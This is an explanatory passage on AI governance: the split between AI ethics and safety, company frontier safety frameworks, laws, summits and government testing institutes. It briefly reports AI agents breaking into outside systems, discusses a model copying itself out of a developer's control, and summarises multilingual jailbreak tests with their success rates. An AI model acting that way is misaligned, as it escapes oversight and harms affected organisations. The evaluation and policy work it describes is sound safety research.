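The complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that much of AI ethics gives engineers nothing they can use. An engineer told to make a model "just" or "inclusive" does not know which part of the training to change or what result would count as success. People also have incompatible ideas of what justice requires. A company can claim to have met a requirement that nobody knows how to test, so a vague requirement may protect people less than a narrow one.

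This description of the ethics literature is only partly right. One of the two prizes at the first conference went to the kind of technical paper that safety researchers ask for. Laufer and colleagues analysed the papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of AI policy and governance. Many members thought the field was too mathematical.

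Remedies can also be precise without changing a model. For example, a duty to publish the sources of training data or a right to appeal to a human is easy to check. Safety researchers have vague goals too, such as the undefined "human values" that Patrick Lin complained about at Asilomar. The scoping argument is a good reason to ask an ethics researcher for a test or a draft clause, but not for the two communities to work apart.

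### Should it be one field?

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the boundary between the communities is a mistake. It compares three definitions of AI safety. In the *Safety Conception*, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. In the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. In the *Engineering Conception*, the field is a branch of safety engineering, so a project must use that discipline's methods to belong.

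Researchers often endorse something like the first definition and then behave as if the second were true. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the first, the Safety Conception, because it best explains why existing safety research belongs together. Methods for testing or inspecting a model work for large and small harms alike, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The two also expect this definition to prevent more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits instead of excluding some experts in advance.

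They reply to the worry that catastrophic risk would then lose priority by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. Work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This is logically sound, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how likely a catastrophe is. The two communities disagree about that and about what evidence could settle it. A rule to fund whatever prevents the most harm cannot help people who estimate the harm so differently.

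The wider definition would not cover all of AI ethics either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on power and legitimacy, or on justice for people AI has already harmed, often has aims other than preventing harm. Many FAccT researchers might therefore see the proposal as a partial merger on the AI safety community's terms. The practical recommendations are easier to accept: shared conferences, funders open to both kinds of work, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies.

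### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The most direct attempt to create a shared venue is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* dates its founding to 2024. Its president, Stuart Russell, helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Admission was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

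The second conference, held at UNESCO in Paris in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The programme covered both communities' concerns. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a session on human rights and democratic values, and the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports calls for international "red lines" to protect both human rights and safety.

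By late 2026 the association had brought the two groups together in person twice and published research from both. That is more than earlier efforts had managed, but the groups have not converged. Roytburg and Miller pointed out in the conference's proceedings that even IASEAI's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They would like some tracks to require technical and social scientists to write together, and they would like tests that check a model's fairness and resistance to misuse together. Their data do not include IASEAI, so they cannot show whether people who meet there later collaborate.

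FAccT has also become slightly more open to AI safety research. The call for its 2027 conference lists "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" among its topics, but still excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". That exclusion would probably rule out a theoretical paper on the goals of a future superintelligence, but not a study of how companies test for loss of control.

### Does the split appear in law?

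Roytburg and Miller believe that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture. Their examples are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which does not address long-term catastrophic risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which they say largely neglects bias. The second example is weak, because the report has a section on bias and its writers included Hoda Heidari, a co-author of *Four Years of FAccT*.

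Narrow laws follow the division between AI ethics and AI safety. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and does not address catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk and leaves discrimination to other laws. Broader measures combine the two. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered issues from civil rights and job losses to biosecurity and foreign actors' training of AI models, as Wang describes. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, including certain kinds of facial recognition, and regulates others, such as hiring. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

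Lawmakers could cover both kinds of harm without waiting for the experts to agree, because a statute can address each in a separate chapter. The disagreement therefore did less damage to legislation than the quarrel of 2023 might suggest. It may matter more in enforcement, since officials have limited staff and must decide which harms to investigate first. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the uses that concern the ethics community.

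## Company safety frameworks: from an evaluator's proposal to law

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic harm, and both rely on the *frontier safety framework*, which a small group of model testers worked out in 2023. A framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The developer promises that if a model reaches a given dangerous capability, stated safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. Anthropic was the first company to make this promise, in September 2023. By 2025 a dozen companies had published frameworks, and lawmakers had begun to write parts of them into law. Only some of these versions retained the strictest part, a duty to stop.

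### An evaluator's proposal

ARC Evals, the model-testing team that later became METR, published its proposal *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. The proposal defines an RSP as a statement of how much AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue.

The main example was biological weapons. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to keep users from getting this help and keep anyone from stealing the model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A developer that could not prevent misuse would not deploy the model, even internally, and one that could not prevent theft would avoid building further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

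ARC Evals hoped scaling policies would attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since whether development stopped would depend on test results. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had also appealed to both groups, but it asked only for research, whereas a scaling policy could prevent the company that wrote it from releasing a product.

As an exception, the proposal allowed a developer to continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

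Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach and for its help with tests. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Models at level 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more useful help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. The policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

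The acknowledgement makes the evaluators' influence unusually easy to trace. But Anthropic's founders already shared the evaluators' concerns, so this was more a joint project than an effort to persuade a reluctant company.

Safety researchers disagreed about responsible scaling policies. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy and that scaling policies were a necessary first step. A rival post, listed on LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page, called them "Risk Management Done Wrong". In late October ARC Evals edited its proposal to say plainly that voluntary policies are not a good substitute for regulation, because readers feared that the original would make them look like one.

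### From one company to twenty

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both kept the conditional structure but used their own terms. OpenAI's framework defines "High" and "Critical" thresholds, while Google DeepMind's defines "Critical Capability Levels".

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed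 policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. An index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments carried no penalty for failing to publish one.

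The companies also worked out a shared vocabulary at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream draws on staff from member firms and on outside experts. It published a paper on the components of frameworks in November 2024, one on thresholds in February 2025 and one on types of risk that June. The forum is a community of practice whose members compete for customers. They know better than outsiders how their tests work but have less reason to recommend thresholds that would delay their own products.

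### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's rule on weapons shows how a framework operates. In May 2025 the company applied it to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

1. *Threat.* Anthropic described a route to catastrophe, in which someone without specialist training uses a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. *Threshold.* Its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
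3. *Test.* In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.
4. *Judgement.* The model had raised scores about two and a half times. Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out.
5. *Safeguard.* Anthropic activated its level 3 protections as a precaution. These included stricter security for the weights and *classifiers*, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

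The fourth step is the weakest. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity", in which models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

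Even so, the threshold led Anthropic to develop more accurate classifiers to comply with its own rule, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones. The evidence for the threshold's effect is Anthropic's own account, but the classifiers exist and cost the company money.

Anthropic's safety policy did not always work as intended. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Nothing in the policy would have led a reader to suspect the gap. The company also revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

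### Agreement in form, differences in substance

Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of the UK AI Security Institute were among the first to survey the new frameworks. Their *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides a framework into three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements across the twelve policies published by December 2025.

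| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

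In August 2024 all three existing policies had capability thresholds and conditions for halting. As more companies adopted policies, fewer elements were common to all of them. By METR's count, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so their policies lack the triggering condition that was central to the original idea. METR also counts an element as present even if it is only a stated intention, so the table probably overstates how much the companies agree.

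The thresholds are worded similarly but have different effects. Anthropic's rule concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerns anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The drafters had probably read each other's work or drawn on the same source. But OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose several freely available models already gave good advice on making a known pathogen. A new model with the same ability could cross OpenAI's threshold, because it would be far more useful than the tools of 2021, but it would not cross Meta's, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

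The frameworks also impose different duties. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a "High" capability, and during the development of one with a "Critical" capability. Amazon has a single level for each type of risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers would delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development.

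*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the frameworks with international risk management standards, which assess risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation, for example, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The AI frameworks mostly describe a dangerous scenario without stating how likely it may become before the developer must act. Thresholds for weapons and for automated research may therefore represent quite different amounts of risk, even if they have the same level number.

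Part of this vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of accident records that aviation regulators have. A developer could still state what probability of disaster it considers acceptable, which would let outsiders object. Ziosi and colleagues also found features in the frameworks that general standards lack, such as quick preliminary tests that trigger deeper ones.

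All these documents concentrate on preventing harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, asks what happens when prevention fails. For example, the frameworks have no agreed procedure for who should do what if a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios in advance. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which one company's agents damaged the security of another, was a concrete example of the problem. The registry is still a proposal, and Mengesha accepts that organisations might file plans they could not carry out.

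### What lawmakers kept

The European Union turned the idea into guidance for a binding law. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, a far wider group than the one behind the 2023 proposal. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

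The code clearly draws on the company policies. Signatories must set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. In 2023 Anthropic had similarly promised to write its level 4 safeguards before any of its models reached level 3. The code also keeps the policies' duty to stop, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

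California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set those thresholds or require a developer to stop when a model reaches one.

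New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law follows California's closely, leaves out the prohibition and takes effect in 2027.

| Text | Who sets the threshold | What the developer must do there | Penalty |
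|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, 2023 | Developer | Add safeguards or pause | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Developer | Add safeguards, or not develop or deploy | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Developer, within set criteria | Make the risk acceptable before proceeding | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developer | Follow its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

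The documents converged on written frameworks and capability thresholds, but not on what a developer must do when a model reaches a threshold. In California, a developer with a weak framework can fully comply with the law.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which had started the series, with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the main changes. The company no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It turned protection against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised two new kinds of document: risk reports every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of public but non-binding safety goals.

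Anthropic had two reasons. First, if it paused while its rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Second, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped ARC Evals with the framing and language of its proposal in 2023, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he took significant responsibility for the change and wrote that he had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

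Critics thought this made the old promise sound weaker than it had been. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but welcomed its honesty, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is better to admit breaking a promise than to break it quietly.

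Both sides have a point. The exception for reckless rivals goes back to the original proposal, but Anthropic has gradually turned it into the normal rule. The first version of its framework limited the exception to an "extreme emergency". The second widened it to cases in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if others do the same or it has a clear lead.

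Anthropic revised the policy before its models reached the levels that required safeguards it doubted it could provide alone. It had kept the promise while the burden was reasonable, and nobody will learn whether it would have done so under a heavy one. Williams and Freund had always thought a real pause unlikely, and on balance they preferred the new policy, but they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. In April 2025, OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

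### A threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI systems that speed up AI research. Such systems could make every other danger arrive sooner, because each generation of models would help build the next one faster.

The definition had changed twice. In 2025 the nearest threshold was a model able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 it became a model able to compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways of meeting the threshold. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company will "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

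Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a 9-fold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, since progress may also depend on computing power.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR reviewed the August edition in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR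 calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a document for investors before its share sale. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner sees good reason to count expectations, because by the time measurements confirm an acceleration, the research that caused it is already over.

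The consequences were modest, and Anthropic's policy does not require a pause. It lists ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour and better internal attempts to defeat the company's own safeguards. Anthropic had declared the last of these goals complete a month earlier, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing an automated system with the results of its public bug bounties. In the policy, Anthropic also advises the whole industry to secure models against top-tier states at this point, but does not commit to doing so alone.

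Outsiders cannot check the decision properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about material risks, so securities law may have prompted this disclosure as much as the framework did.

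Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which the forecasting company FutureSearch cites, says the model has not reached Google's own thresholds for automated research. Google's models may be less useful for research, or the two companies may be measuring different things. A shared threshold would have made their results comparable.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is two pages long including the signatures. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord came after several companies disclosed that their models had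 broken into outside systems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
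- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The second layer resembles an older proposal by Jonas Schuett. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises his argument that developers need internal auditors because the high cost of a pause tempts them to comply only superficially.

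The accord goes further on outside auditing than California's SB 53, under which developers must describe how they use outside assessors but need not be audited. It is weaker than earlier frameworks in other respects. None of its four layers requires a developer to stop at a stated level of capability. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

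Those on the signatories' side disagreed about the accord's purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

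The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A framework should produce costly decisions like this, but it is unclear whether a threshold or the public alarm about the break-ins prompted this one.

### Did the frameworks prepare the law or delay it?

ARC Evals wanted voluntary policies to give the world "practice" for regulation. The plan largely worked in one respect, because lawmakers adopted written frameworks, capability thresholds and publication. This combination is distinctive enough that lawmakers probably took it from the company policies. Williams and Freund call those policies a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies that already had a framework could comply with SB 53 at little extra cost, which may help explain why it passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

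The law also influenced company frameworks. More than half of the first twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). By then the AI Act was in force, and the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul was approaching or had passed. Some developers probably wrote a policy because they expected to need one.

To show that voluntary promises delayed the law, critics would need to identify a legislature or governor who held back because of them. SB 1047 is weak evidence because Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He did not argue that the companies were already regulating themselves. Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing" as he signed the accord seems to be better evidence, but he had promised earlier the same day never to stifle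 the technology, so he would probably have resisted strict rules without the accord.

A stronger criticism is that the frameworks limited how much American laws required. California made developers keep their promises but let them decide what to promise. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites a study which found that companies had met earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Legal force should make companies more consistent, but it cannot prevent a developer from promising less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it can change its more ambitious voluntary policy without breaking the law. It dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

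## AI summits and the network of government safety institutes

In November 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published the first scaling policy, ministers from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The meeting started two kinds of cooperation, which soon diverged. Political leaders kept holding summits, but by February 2025 safety was no longer the main theme. Several governments also set up institutes to test AI models, and the institutes' staff kept working together even after politicians renamed some of the institutes.

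### How Britain prepared the first summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and the AI safety network played a large part in preparing it. Paul Christiano and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio advised the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, which was building a team to test models, and ARC Evals was one of its partners. In October officials published a discussion paper on the abilities and risks of frontier AI, including loss of control, and a guide to good practice for companies that began with "responsible capability scaling". ARC Evals had published its proposal for scaling policies a month earlier. The advisers, the distinctive phrase and the timing suggest that experts shaped the framing. They probably met little resistance, since Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety.

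The government invited about 150 people from other governments (including China's), companies such as OpenAI and Tencent, and several dozen universities and non-profits. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, attended alongside the Center for AI Safety. But the hosts had already chosen the topics. Three of the first day's discussions covered misuse, sudden leaps in ability and loss of control, and a fourth covered harm to society, such as bias and election interference. More than 100 signatories, including trade unions and rights groups, complained in an open letter that the event was closed and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

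Diplomats had agreed the declaration before the summit and the British government published it on the first day, so the guests could not argue over its wording. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union. They warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and attributed the danger to misuse and to failures of control. They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, but mostly in a list of matters that needed attention. They supported a scientific report on the risks but accepted no specific duties.

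On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. This agreement gave the new government institutes their main task.

### From safety to action and impact

Each later host widened the agenda.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Theme | Severe risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Safety of frontier AI | The central subject |
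| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | One of three aims; ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | A brief reference to earlier voluntary commitments |
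| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Sharing the benefits of AI | Security and trustworthiness, in general terms |

Companies also made their commitments on frontier safety frameworks at the Seoul summit. The AI Action Summit in Paris produced a fund for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. The Indian hosts organised their AI Impact Summit around people, planet and progress.

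American policy changed even more sharply. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) quotes speeches by two vice-presidents. In London in 2023, Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. She disagreed with the British hosts by giving present harm equal weight, but her subject was still risk. In Paris in 2025, J.D. Vance told delegates he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

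The change of theme began before Donald Trump returned to office, so his return does not explain it. Leaders had put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in Seoul while Joe Biden was still president, and France chose "action" as its theme before the American election. Both later hosts had their own reasons for the change. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI.

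The new administration had a clearer effect on whether the United States signed summit texts. The United States refused to sign in Paris, where Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, because it found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which required little of them.

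Bommasani thinks the summits build political momentum but are too entangled in geopolitics, and too imprecise, for scientists to reach a consensus there. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, has called for AI governance that puts people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

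### A network of testers

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Other governments followed. The institutes' staff form a community of practice in the strict sense, because they share a craft. They write test questions, run models, grade the answers and debate whether the grades are meaningful. They also share free testing programs, such as the British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

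At the Seoul summit, the leaders also signed a statement of intent to link the institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the statement promised "complementarity and interoperability" but set no specific goals or mechanisms. The members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November and issued its *Mission Statement* (2024) the same day. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not a member.

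Governments decide who belongs to the network, but its members increasingly meet as researchers do, alongside major machine learning conferences. They did so in Vancouver and San Diego in 2025 and in Seoul in 2026. The Australian government's list of those represented in Vancouver does not include Kenya.

### Two models in ten languages

The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a larger exercise in February 2025 and one on AI agents in July 2025. The February exercise had two parts. The cybersecurity part used more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the other part, which tested whether a model that refuses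 a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages.

1. The institutes assembled 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 tried to trick a model into breaking its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.
2. They translated the prompts, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
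3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download.
4. A third model acted as judge and decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
5. Human annotators at the institutes checked the judge's decisions, and their own decisions took precedence.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting trick instructions. Surprisingly, they did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

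Japan's institute also ran the models itself and found a much larger gap between Japanese and English on trick instructions, which worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. They worked on the other model 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. An average across all five kinds of harm can therefore hide a serious weakness in one of them.

The judge performed worse than the models' average scores might suggest. Japanese annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers to the crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. It never rejected a Japanese answer that the annotators accepted, so the Japanese team thought it promising as a screening tool. But because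 it missed about half or more of the unacceptable answers, it cannot establish that a model is safe. Its record on rejections may also overstate its accuracy, because the annotators could see its decisions before making their own.

The same judge also made different errors in different languages. Kenya's annotators found that it sometimes marked safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe, the opposite of its usual error in Japanese. The overview gives a disagreement rate of 8.3% for French, while France's section reports 3% on whether answers were acceptable, so the two figures probably measure different things. Canada's team assessed Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer described anything improper there. In Telugu, many answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, so a model can get a better safety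 score by failing to understand what it was asked.

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages to what the models wrote rather than to differences between annotators. But most languages had few annotators, and the main results come from a single run of each test. The exercise was mainly meant to test the testing method, and it is more useful for that purpose.

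### A common method and its limits

In July 2026, the network turned such lessons into guidance for outside evaluators who test models with existing question sets. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), issued under the initials of the network's new name, advises them to state why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, and then choose questions that measure it. They should grade all models by the same criteria, but may prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do. If a model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. The multilingual exercise had shown that this check was necessary, although the network also borrowed heavily from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency.

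The guidance leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results. These areas matter most for loss of control and biological weapons, so the institutes' formal agreement covers the easier part of their work. The institutes are open about this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list of agreed practices and open questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance. Testers can publish the parts they agree on and keep working on the rest, unlike diplomats drafting a summit declaration, who have to find words that everyone can sign.

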